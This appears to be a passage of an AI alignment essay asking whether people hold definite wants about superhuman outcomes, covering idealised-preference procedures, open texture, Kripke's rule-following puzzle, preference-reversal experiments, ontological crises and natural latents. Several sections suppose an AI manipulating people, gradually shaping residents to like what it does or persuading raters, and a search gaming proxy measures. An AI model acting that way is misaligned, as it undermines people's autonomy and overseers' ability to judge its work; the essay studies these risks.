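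Leila asks about her possible selves tomorrow. She learns from an honest answer that, in the first future, a drug she hadn't agreed to take has changed what she cares about. She wouldn't hand her decisions to that self, however content it was. In the other two futures she is safe, free and recognisably herself, and she slightly prefers the self in the district because it will learn something. The self she chooses then picks a delegate for the day after, and so on. Thirty years later, a delegate who has lived under the new rules has an opinion of them that today's Leila couldn't have formed.

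The AI can't foresee that opinion, but it can predict that nearly any later Leila would object if the AI had made the choice irreversible on the first day. So the chain rules out imposing the treatment and favours a trial that people can abandon. The trial goes further than an imitator would, because an imitator would offer only familiar reforms. But the chain doesn't settle whether the new society is good, which people have to find out by living in it.

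They may also change as they live in it. Suppose life in the district weakens Leila's desire for privacy by a tenth of a percent each day. No single day's change would make her distrust the person she would be the next day, yet after ten years less than 3% of the desire would remain. She would have gradually reached almost the same state that she refused to enter all at once. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already become who they are through a long series of small choices, with the same risk of going wrong. That reply is fair when nobody is steering the changes, but an AI that compared thousands of possible districts might find one whose residents gradually come to like whatever the AI does.

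Narrow elicitation can't detect this kind of manipulation, because the person doesn't understand how it works and would accept "chance" as the explanation. In the appendix's example, a ten-second advert chosen by a brilliant marketer leads someone to devote themselves to making paperclips five years later. The proposed defence is to consider all the adverts the person might have seen instead, as long as they had no strong preference between them beforehand. Almost all the resulting versions of the person think that a world of paperclips would be bad, so the AI should disregard the one that doesn't. This defence requires the AI to be able to say what would have happened if a clever opponent had acted differently, and Christiano and colleagues admit that this may remain an open problem even if the AI is honest.

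They also point out that the majority can be wrong. Suppose that people slowly go mad in most possible atmospheres and stay sane only in the normal one. Averaging over atmospheres would then treat the judgments of mad people as the considered human view. So they would give more weight to conditions like those people have always lived in. This is sensible for air, but a new kind of society is almost by definition unlike those conditions. The rule would pull Leila's city back towards familiar ways of living and bring back some of the restriction the procedure was supposed to avoid.

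### Advisors who disagree or become strangers

Philosophers had already tried to define what is good for people in this way. In the 1980s Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want them to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead, because milk is hard to digest. Michael Smith gave a similar account of what people have reason to do in *The Moral Problem* (1994), and expected fully rational people to reach the same conclusions. If he is right, an AI's choice of procedure matters much less, since every good procedure should give the same answer.

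David Sobel doubted that one advisor could know enough to compare two lives fairly, because the advisor would have to know what each is like from the inside. Someone who remembers a hundred lives can't also know what it is like to live one of them without knowing the others. If the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, the advisor has no single point of view from which to compare them. Versions of the advisor who learned the same facts in a different order might also disagree.

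Connie Rosati objects that the advisor may lack authority, because absorbing so much information would change someone's character, and the original person might have no reason to treat the changed person's preferences as their own. Sobel adds that the advisor might see ordinary life as we see life with severe brain damage, and think death preferable.

Railton's version has a partial defence, because his advisor says what it would want if it were about to take the ordinary person's place, rather than what it wants for itself. This works well for Lonnie, who wants to feel better both before and after he learns about milk, but less well for the privacy treatment, where the advisor's own view of privacy may have changed.

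Yudkowsky's Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could say how an AI should work, and Yudkowsky accepts that his answer would probably depend on how he was educated. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes a similar point by contrasting a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who is curious about patterns on an enormous grid. It is hard to say how much of the scientist's curiosity was already in the hunter-gatherer and how much came from education. Even so, Fred as he is now would clearly not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

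Limiting Yudkowsky's "distance", or moving one day at a time as in the chain of delegates, helps with Rosati's objection because the person recognises each new advisor, but it does little to resolve disagreement between possible idealised selves. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people could idealise themselves in many ways and end up with different values, and that no fact about the world makes one way correct. Asking an idealised self which way to use doesn't help, because each may approve of the process that produced it. Carlsmith can see the appeal of a world of happy puppies, but not necessarily of the world that a vastly enhanced version of himself would like most. He concludes that people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become, and must partly create themselves by choosing.

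Yudkowsky said in 2004 that he could live with several self-consistent endpoints as long as each was a nice place to live. That is reasonable if people today would recognise all of them as nice. With the privacy treatment, however, people at different endpoints might disagree about which ones are nice. Choosing between a tree of judges and a chain of delegates would then partly determine what people want, so developers can't treat the choice as a technical detail to settle on their own.

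### Extending concepts as people would

An AI will often have to apply human concepts to new cases without any formal procedure. If someone tells it not to manipulate people, for example, it has the word and some familiar examples to work from, but no instructions for a situation that has never arisen. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) argues that philosophers already do this kind of work. They propose an account of a concept, test it on strange cases, and revise either the account or their judgment of the case.

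Carlsmith asks for philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and calls it "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct kind. For instance, existing moral practice doesn't clearly settle whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. People may want an AI to extend that practice as they would, even if they can't describe how they would do it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of such philosophy, but he is more worried about whether they will be disposed to do it.

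Manipulation is his main example. People probably care a great deal about not being manipulated, but they have only a rough idea of where it begins. Brainwashing clearly counts, but emotional rhetoric may not. A superintelligent AI would be able to predict and influence people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser, and it might not be able to ask them what is acceptable, because the case might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. It might also foresee that people would say yes to one wording of the question and no to another, so asking could itself be manipulative.

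This difficulty also affects the formal procedures, because somebody has to put the questions to the judges in the tree and the delegates in the chain. Christiano and colleagues block one form of it by having each future rated by people who do not live in it, so an AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please. But the AI could still gain by describing that future persuasively to the raters.

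Carlsmith doesn't think most philosophical mistakes would be disastrous. People make them all the time, and a strange borderline case of life may matter less because it is borderline. An AI also doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone, so he would leave the harder questions until obedient AIs can help with them. Researchers may need to settle what counts as manipulation sooner, since those AIs would already be in a position to manipulate them. He accepts that an AI's understanding of manipulation may have to be much closer to a human's than his argument about "schmonesty" requires.

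Carlsmith suggests training on good examples of people extending a concept in a live situation, and having the best human judges assess reasoning they couldn't have produced themselves. AI assistance might then help them assess more than they could alone. But ethicists never get the kind of feedback that forecasters get when they find out what happened.

A commenter on the essay thinks this understates the difficulty. Human assessments may not be safe once a superhuman system optimises against them. Philosophers also disagree so much that many of their conclusions and methods must be wrong, so developers would have to either impose one tradition on everyone or have the AI reproduce the full range of disagreement. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy to use with that of whom an AI should be aligned to, which is fair but doesn't answer either. The commenter most fears an AI that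 surpasses people at most things but is subtly bad at philosophy. By then it might be too late for people to stop, unless the AI recognised the weakness and understood why it mattered.

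## Whether people want anything definite where nobody can judge the result

An AI can be bad at extending human concepts only if some ways of extending them are better than others. Christiano asked how anyone could work out what a person wants from a complete table of their behaviour. He allowed that cognitive science might one day find the answer, but thought it much more likely that researchers would learn that the question wasn't well defined. If it isn't, an AI could know everything about people and still find no fact about which new society they want.

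### Ignorance, missing wants and conflict

Sometimes people know what they want but can't tell whether a plan will provide it. Ana wants relief from pain, but she doesn't know enough to tell from a new molecule's formula whether it would help.

Sometimes nothing about people as they are now settles whether they want an outcome. If all of Leila's thinking about privacy has taken her desire for it for granted, she may have no definite want about the treatment that would remove that desire and leave her content.

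A person's wants can also conflict. If a drug would end Ana's pain but leave her too drowsy to look after her children, she has reasons both to take it and to refuse it, and perhaps no ranking of the two. Different people's wants can conflict too, as when half a city wants a change that the other half hates.

Better information can fix ignorance, but not missing or conflicting wants. An AI could tell Ana what the molecule does, but even if she knew all of pharmacology, she couldn't work out from that alone whether relief matters more than alertness. The notation *x* ≽ *y* means that people want *x* at least as much as *y*. An ignorant person has a ranking of this kind but doesn't know which outcome a plan leads to. When wants are missing or in unresolved conflict, neither *x* ≽ *y* nor *y* ≽ *x* holds, whereas both hold when someone is indifferent. If Ana were indifferent between drowsy relief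 and alert pain, she would choose the drug once it was made slightly less sedating, so if she is still torn after that change, she wasn't indifferent.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that training an AI on human preferences is reliable only if people have a preference between every pair of options. A reward model gives every output a number, so it always ranks one above another or scores them equally, and can't represent two outputs as impossible to rank. Some researchers would rather align AI with the norms of a role, such as a doctor's, but those norms can also conflict and leave options unranked.

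These conditions can look alike because people in any of them may say "I don't know". Imagining that someone is told every relevant fact helps tell them apart. If the person would reach the same answer however they learned the facts, they were ignorant. If their answer would depend on the order in which they learned the facts, there was probably no answer beforehand.

### Concepts that nobody has finished defining

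In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most concepts drawn from experience have gaps, a feature he called open texture. As Shapiro and Roberts (2019) roughly define it in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor any other fact determines whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. People have never decided whether such a creature would be a cat, because they have never needed to.

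Gaps of Waismann's kind differ from ordinary vagueness because nobody can foresee all the cases, so nobody can close every gap in advance. People who find "tall" too vague, by contrast, can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres tall.

Technology has already exposed one such gap. For most of history, the woman who produced an egg also carried the child, and usually raised it. Suppose a charter from that time promised every orphaned or disputed child a home with its mother. Its writers knew what they wanted in every case they had met. Now one woman can supply the egg, another can carry the child and a third can raise it. The promise doesn't determine where that child should live, and even a perfect record of the writers' thoughts might not.

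Another of Waismann's examples is less convincing. He asked what people would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers think that people use "gold" for whatever natural kind chemists turn out to be dealing with. On this view, people would not know at first whether the substance was gold, but chemists could find out. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) criticises Waismann for failing to separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge, and this criticism seems to apply to the gold example. It does not apply to the charter, because no discovery about the three women would show which of them its writers had in mind. Shapiro and Roberts add that the right way to classify things depends on the purpose, as when cooks group tomatoes with lettuce but biologists group them with oranges.

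People use concepts like these to describe what they want. For example, they want to consent to changes in their lives, and the ordinary idea of consent assumes that the person asking can't work out in advance which wording will get a yes. An AI that could work this out might make the meaning of "consent" as unsettled as that of "mother".

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke drew a more radical argument from Wittgenstein's work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes in detail. Suppose Octavia has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

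*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her earlier sums fit both functions. If she intends to go on as before, perhaps she should answer 5. The sceptic accepts her memory of what she did but challenges her to name a fact that makes it true that she meant plus.

Her tendency to give the sum when asked doesn't settle whether she means plus or quus, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She has no tendency to answer questions about those numbers in any particular way, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for them. One could reply that she would give the sum if she had a large enough brain. Paul Boghossian objects that with a brain the size of the universe she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, which doesn't show that she has the potential to become world champion.

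The argument applies to wants as well as words, because an outcome can fit a desire or fail to, much as an answer can fit the meaning of "plus" or fail to. Leila's views on every society she has heard of suggest that she wants fairness. Those views also fit a want for "quairness", which matches fairness in all those societies but differs from it in any city run under the new rules. In Ana's case, several readings of her wants fitted her behaviour, and an observer couldn't tell which was right. Kripke's sceptic goes further and denies that there is any fact about which reading is right. Boghossian's reply also casts doubt on some idealised preferences, since what Leila would want with a vastly larger mind may not be something she wants now in any sense.

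However, the puzzle doesn't show that superhuman tasks are special, because it would make 68 + 57 as unsettled as the future of Leila's city. Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". David Lewis replied that addition is the better candidate for what Octavia meant, because adding continues as before when the numbers get large, whereas quadding requires a switch. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. James Shaw has since defended a version of Lewis's reply that relies only on the everyday idea of a regular continuation.

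Something like this seems right for addition, where one continuation is clearly the most regular, but there may be several regular ways to extend people's past judgments about privacy. People can value privacy because they desire it, or because it protects them from others' power. The treatment that removes the desire may be harmless if the first reason is what matters, and alarming if the second is. Solving Kripke's puzzle would therefore not fill the gaps Waismann described.

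### Preferences that people form when asked

Experiments suggest that what people want may be unsettled even in fairly familiar matters. For *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. People with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

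The table shows how often each combination occurred across the six pairs that the researchers analysed.

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safer bet, they still put the higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. The students didn't seem indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of their preference for the safer bet at about 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether or not they later priced the long shot higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it too little, but have no such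 starting point when they choose.

Another 14 students played for real money after careful instruction. The researchers interviewed the 11 who had switched and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after seeing how someone could keep taking points from them through a series of trades that each looked acceptable. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

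In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering a question instead of reporting ones they already had. The experiments with bets only partly support this. In a later experiment, nearly two-thirds of the reversals were attributed to people overpricing the long shot, meaning they would rather have had the price they named than the bet. That looks more like a pricing mistake than a missing preference, though Slovic warns against assuming that choices reveal the true preference. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

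The traders in those markets may have discovered what they wanted, or they may have learned from the penalties to answer consistently. The six experiments in *Coherent arbitrariness* show that people can be consistent without starting from a settled preference. Arbitrary numbers, sometimes taken from participants' social security numbers, strongly influenced their first valuations of familiar products. Their later valuations were consistent with the first, so the pattern looked as if it came from stable preferences. Experience with a product didn't weaken the effect.

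Lichtenstein and Slovic used bets of nearly equal value, and few people would hesitate to choose $400 over $4. The effect is probably greatest when options are close in value or differ in ways that are hard to trade off against each other. A new society might differ from the present one in hundreds of such ways.

The people who rate AI outputs may also be forming preferences on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that this happens particularly when tasks are ambiguous or involve values. If a rater prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, developers can still reasonably treat this as a weak preference, but the result depends on which contexts they use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the question could shift people's stated preferences, although the effect varied between settings. The researchers consider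 this useful because developers can encourage preferences that fit the assumptions behind their training method. When people have no prior view, however, the choice of question partly determines their answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* accepts that preferences constantly drift and that value may be indeterminate, which standard utility theory ignores. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that an AI can influence what people want. An AI that respects people and one that has shaped their wants to suit itself may then satisfy those wants equally well, so measuring satisfaction alone can't distinguish the two.

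### Standards that separate at the extremes

The blogger Scott Alexander uses happiness to show how people can share a concept in ordinary life and disagree about extreme cases. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Latin American countries do best on positive emotion, and African countries on how meaningful people find their lives. People can agree that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain without choosing between these measures. Children learn the word from examples like these, so two people can form slightly different concepts and rarely notice.

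Alexander thinks moral standards work similarly. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is right. But taken to the limit, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious standard might recommend filling it with people singing hymns.

Such a separation isn't always serious. If scores on two standards are normally distributed and correlate at 0.9 across a million possible plans, the best plan by one standard will on average score about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean on that standard and about 4.4 on the other. Supporters of the other standard would lose little by accepting it. Alexander suspects that moral standards diverge much more seriously, because they agree only on a small set of familiar cases, and that outside those cases one standard's ideal may be abominable by another.

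Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that gets human wants slightly wrong, but people may not want anything definite, and that problem would remain even if the AI got their wants right. Alexander finds several competing standards within his own moral intuitions, so a perfect model of him would include the conflict between them.

### Goals stated in discarded concepts

A goal can also become unclear when an agent learns more. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis because the agent has replaced its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the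 world, and its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one.

He proposes translating the goal. Let U(*o*) be the value of each state *o* in the old model, and let φ(*o* | *n*) be the probability with which a new state *n* corresponds to *o*. The value of the new state is then

sum over old states of φ(*o* | *n*) × U(*o*).

A program searches for φ together with a map in the other direction. It adjusts both maps until the two models' predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will see match as closely as possible when translated.

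De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation the program found matched the old ends to the new ends, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end. It matched the new middle place to each of the two old inner places with a probability of about one half.

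If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would give the new middle place a value of about 0.5. That value is just an average. The agent's programmers chose the goal when the model had no such place, so the 0.5 doesn't mean that the agent half wants to stand there.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also notes that people face similar crises. The corridor example suggests that the wants most likely to survive are those whose objects people can recognise without relying on a particular theory. The agent could recognise the ends by sight under either model, but it could tell the inner places apart only by using its model. People can likewise recognise relief from pain whatever they come to believe about the brain. Wanting to remain the same person through a gradual change of mind depends much more on a theory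 of what a person is.

### Why many superhuman tasks escape the problem

People often apply old wants to new things successfully. When surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, few patients probably had a settled opinion about being unconscious during an operation, but they already wanted to avoid agony. New medicines are often easy to judge because they are meant to restore familiar kinds of health. Open texture may be everywhere in principle, but it causes trouble only when one of the strange cases occurs, and some, such as a cat growing to a gigantic size, don't.

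People also often want a particular effect without having a view on how to achieve it. They would count a nuclear waste store as a failure if it leaked, even if they had never thought about the shape of its tunnels. People do care about some means, such as experiments on unwilling patients, but their objections to these are usually definite too. This reply is weaker when a plan changes the people who will judge its effects, as the privacy treatment would.

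Conflict between wants is sometimes avoidable. In the comments on Armstrong's *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, one reader argued that "flourishing" means different things to different people and that it would be better to aim for improvements everyone can support. The same approach can work for one person. A drug that relieved Ana's pain and left her alert would satisfy both her wants, and she might well need superhuman help to find one. An AI that found such a drug would not have to decide which want mattered more.

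When people don't want anything definite, an AI can leave the choice to them. A reader of Christiano's post suggested that an AI should then by default protect people's power to act for themselves, even if this predictably satisfies fewer of their preferences. This seems sensible, but leaving things as they are also has consequences. If the AI never opens the new district, the people who would have done well there lose that chance.

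Asking people to decide is also different from finding out what they already wanted. According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers faced with a case that a word doesn't cover can simply decide it, let the word acquire more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Leila's neighbours could similarly decide what privacy should mean in the district, and would then want something definite where they hadn't before.

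People's decision is only really their own if the AI hasn't steered it. An AI could test for this by asking different groups the same question with equivalent wordings and different starting figures. If the answers varied with the wording, the AI shouldn't report any of them as what people wanted all along. If the answers agreed, that would be better evidence that people wanted something definite, though all the wordings might share a slant that nobody had noticed.

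### The drug and the new society

Both the drug and the new society involve wants that are definite, conflicting and missing, but in very different proportions.

| State of the want | The drug | The new society |
|---|---|---|
| Definite, and people can tell whether the outcome satisfies it | Less pain next week | Enough food and the freedom to leave |
| Definite, but whether the outcome will satisfy it is unknown | No liver damage after thirty years | Courts that still protect poor regions in a century |
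| Conflicting | Relief or alertness | Personal freedom or equality |
| Missing | Whether the drug has helped if Ana still feels pain but no longer minds it, or much else | Whether it is good to be content without any desire for privacy |

For most painkillers, gaps in what people want are a minor concern. Researchers mainly need to know what the drug will do, and an AI that forecasts well and reports honestly can tell them a great deal.

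Definite wants also rule out any plan for the new society that would starve or trap people, however unusual its other features. But many plans may remain, and choosing among them depends largely on wants that conflict or are missing. More knowledge would shorten the list but might not identify a best plan.

### What each position loses

The case for imitation is weakened least if people have no definite wants about some things, because it doesn't depend on knowing what people want. Declining to design a new society is also a smaller loss if people have no settled want for one. But "human-like" may not always have a definite meaning either. H(*a* | *s*), the probability that a human in situation *s* would take action *a*, is hard to make sense of if the situation involves more information than any human could take in. For example, if Octavia is given more numbers than she can finish reading,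 she has no tendency to add them that an imitator could copy.

Where people want nothing definite, a learned model of intent has no correct answer to learn. This limits both Millidge's expectation that judgments of outcomes will generalise well and Wentworth's hope that training can pick out the concept of human values in a network. If a reward model scores one society at 7.1 and another at 6.8, the difference may come entirely from the model. A more accurate model would return no ranking for the two, and would reject only plans that did worse by people's definite wants. Such a model would still be enough for Ana's painkiller and for the waste store.

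Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will get human wants slightly wrong, which assumes that people want something definite. Where they don't, an AI that ranks outcomes in an unfamiliar way isn't necessarily mistaken. This only partly weakens their argument, because people's wish not to die is as definite as any want they have. Strong optimisation also tends to produce extreme outcomes, where standards that usually agree give different verdicts and concepts no longer clearly apply. Even an AI with a perfect model of people would then have to make choices that their wants didn't settle.

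Carlsmith's proposal to limit an AI's conduct is less affected by this problem because it doesn't require a complete ranking of outcomes. It is more vulnerable when it comes to manipulation. If the concept of manipulation has gaps of the kind Waismann described, an AI might satisfy every definite rule against it and still influence people in ways they have no settled view about.

Procedures for extending human judgment can still make up for what people don't know, but they can't discover wants that don't exist. If a procedure gives an answer where no want exists, that answer is partly a product of the procedure. Yudkowsky's proposal that the AI hold back when the possible results vary widely then becomes essential, because otherwise the AI would treat one of several possible futures as the one people had wanted all along.

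## What natural abstraction implies about unfamiliar cases

Waismann's idea of open texture suggests that almost any concept has cases where it is unclear whether the concept applies, and an AI doing superhuman work might meet such cases often. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has done most to develop, gives some reason to hope that many concepts still apply clearly in cases people have never met. If the distinction between trees and everything else is a feature of the world, people and AIs should draw it in roughly the same place, even for trees that nobody has seen yet.

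In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly research update, Wentworth explains the idea with a gas in a sealed box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. An observer who starts with even the slightest uncertainty soon can't predict anything beyond what follows from the gas's energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A superintelligence couldn't measure every molecule perfectly either, so it would face the same limit. Any mind that wants to predict the gas will therefore end up with something equivalent to temperature.

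According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the detail in one part of the world makes no difference to things far away, so very different learners should summarise that part in roughly the same way, and everyday human concepts should mostly be such summaries. Babies provide some evidence for this, because they can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That would be impossible if they had to choose among all the ways of sorting the world, so they must already have most of the likely meanings.

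A concept of this kind can survive big discoveries. When people first looked at wood under a microscope and found that it was made of cells, they learned something new about trees and went on calling the same things trees.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea an exact form. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A latent Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions. One is mediation:

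P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

This means that the two parts are independent given Λ. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. The other condition is redundancy:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

This means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose Carol flips a bent coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. If she doesn't know the coin's bias, which is its probability of landing heads, she can learn a lot about the second run from the first, since 700 heads in one suggests about 700 in the other. Once she knows the bias, the first run gives her no further information about the second, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

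It meets the redundancy condition only approximately. For a nearly fair coin, the proportion of heads in a run has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016.

Both runs will therefore give nearly the same estimate, but neither can determine the bias to three decimal places. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, a single run gives the correct bias to the nearest tenth about 90% of the time. The parts also have to be large enough, so the bias isn't a natural latent over two single flips, because one flip gives very little information about it.

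Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. For example, a father's height and his son's are related, but you can't work out everything that connects them from either height alone.

### Why one agent's concept must appear in another's

Suppose Alice explains the two runs by the coin's bias. Bob has never thought of bias, and explains them by how the metal is distributed and how Carol flicks her thumb. His explanation, M, may contain much that Alice's lacks. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, M must still determine it.

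In the exact case, the proof starts from the fact that the two runs are independent given M, so anything computed from the first run is independent of anything computed from the second. Alice can compute Λ from either run and get the same answer, so Λ is independent of itself given M. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it has one possible value, so M determines Λ.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the conclusion also holds only approximately. Suppose Alice's latent is whether heads came up more often than tails in the first run. Someone who has seen only the second run has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about this, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about twice that, or 0.12 bits.

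Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use the complete record of the first run as his latent, since that trivially accounts for any connection between the runs. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if it can be determined from the first run. Bob could also use the second run, so Alice's latent must be determinable from that run too.

The result requires Alice and Bob to divide the observations into the same two parts, and each must have a latent that fully explains how the parts are connected. Most importantly, they must give the same probability to every possible combination of observations. They don't need similar brains or training, and they can disagree about everything else.

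The theory is still incomplete. In episode *15* (2022) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Wentworth said that it couldn't yet handle mathematical concepts, even though they seem very natural. In 2025 he and Lorell thought they had proved that the strict kind of natural latent described here exists whenever a looser kind does, but the proof had a fatal flaw. In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of them warned that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models was probably very confused.

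### Applying an old concept to a new artefact

Suppose an AI designs a nuclear waste store that no engineer understands, and engineers dig test wells on two sides of it. If waste escapes, groundwater carries it to both sides, so the readings from either side alone are enough to estimate roughly how much has escaped. Given that amount, any remaining differences between the readings come from chance local conditions. The amount of escaped waste is then a natural latent over the two sets of readings.

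The AI may think about rock in terms that no geologist would recognise. But if it expects the same readings as the engineers and can explain why the two sides go together, its model must contain the amount of escaped waste in some form. The engineers' concept of a leak therefore applies to a store whose workings they can't follow, because the concept depends on what comes out of the store. This is fairly good news for superhuman tasks that people define by their effects, although it doesn't establish whether the store will leak.

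*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* includes a similar example about colour. If a learner has found a latent for redness that works for both cars and apples, and later discovers ink, it should be able to apply that latent to ink without relearning it. But the theorem in the title covers only the kinds of thing already in the mixture, here cars and apples. If a latent stays natural whatever their proportions, it is natural for each alone, and it extends to ink only if ink follows the same pattern.

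An AI's concepts for how an artefact works inside may be much harder for humans to share than its concepts for the artefact's effects. A commenter on *The Plan* points out that nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C. A simulation gives the answer, but a diagram of the causes would have too many arrows for a person to follow. An AI that can keep track of more interactions at once might have useful concepts for these causes that no human could hold in mind.

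Natural abstractions also have blurred edges. The AXRP interviewer asked Wentworth about whales, which people once classed as fish, and he replied that concepts are like clusters of similar things. A cluster can have a definite centre and shape without a sharp boundary, and a whale lies near the edge of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster. Now that biologists can read genes, it makes sense for most purposes to class whales as mammals, but someone studying their body shape may still learn more from fish.

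So the hypothesis doesn't get rid of open texture. The old charter promised every child a home with its mother, but the woman who supplied the egg, the woman who carried the child and the woman who raised it may belong to three natural categories. An AI could have the same three concepts as people and still not know which one the charter's writers would have wanted.

### Where people and the AI expect different things

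An AI is useful for superhuman work largely because it predicts some things much better than people do, which conflicts with the theorem's main assumption that people and the AI share predictions. Where people have no expectations at all, they have no predictions to share, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem in *Natural Latents* doesn't always hold when there are small disagreements about the observations, although a version based on an idealised learner does. This was the reply to a reader who suggested that if a superintelligence wasn't much better than humanity at predicting some part of the world, its concepts for that part should roughly match ours.

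*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows how badly natural abstraction can fail. Suppose a cable carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and the output matches the input exactly, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs only noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a thousand trillion.

The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the length of the message. For Alice, the message is a natural latent because either end of the cable reveals it with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the two ends have nothing in common, so his natural latent is empty and differs from Alice's by a million bits.

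Some readers thought that Alice and Bob obviously disagree about the cable, and that KL divergence is the wrong measure of how close they are. That seems fair, since Bob would need overwhelming evidence to adopt Alice's view. The post describes a way of constructing latents that limits the damage, but the limit gets weaker as the number of parts grows. Another reader doubted that concepts should always survive a small update, because one short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. This is a good point about science, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who has given an AI instructions in the old terms. De Blanc's agent faced the same difficulty when its corridor went from four places to five.

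A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued that an AI can't predict the world much more accurately than people do while using human concepts. An AI that did predict more accurately would still understand people well, but only by modeling their flawed concepts, much as a historian of science can reason about phlogiston. If that is right, an AI's concepts match human ones least where the AI is most superhuman.

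However, Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two parts they are comparing. Physicists and everyone else have very different ideas of what a table is made of, but they expect to see the same things from either side. Engineers may likewise agree with an AI about what two sets of wells would show after a leak, even if they disagree about how likely a leak is in the next 100,000 years. Whether such shared observations exist depends on the task. Another commenter on *Natural Latents* noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine. For example, a happy crowd and a crowd of actors pretending to be happy can look the same on camera.

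### When a search breaks the pattern

Ana's pain shows in what she says, how she sleeps and how she moves. In ordinary life, each is a good sign of pain by itself, and they go together because of the pain. But a drug found by optimising these signs can change them without relieving the pain.

Suppose an AI tests a million compounds, of which only ten relieve pain, and accepts those that improve both patients' reported pain and their sleep. If each measure gives a false positive for 1% of the useless compounds, and the errors are independent, about 100 useless compounds will pass along with the ten good ones. More than nine in ten of the accepted compounds will then be useless, even though each measure is rarely wrong.

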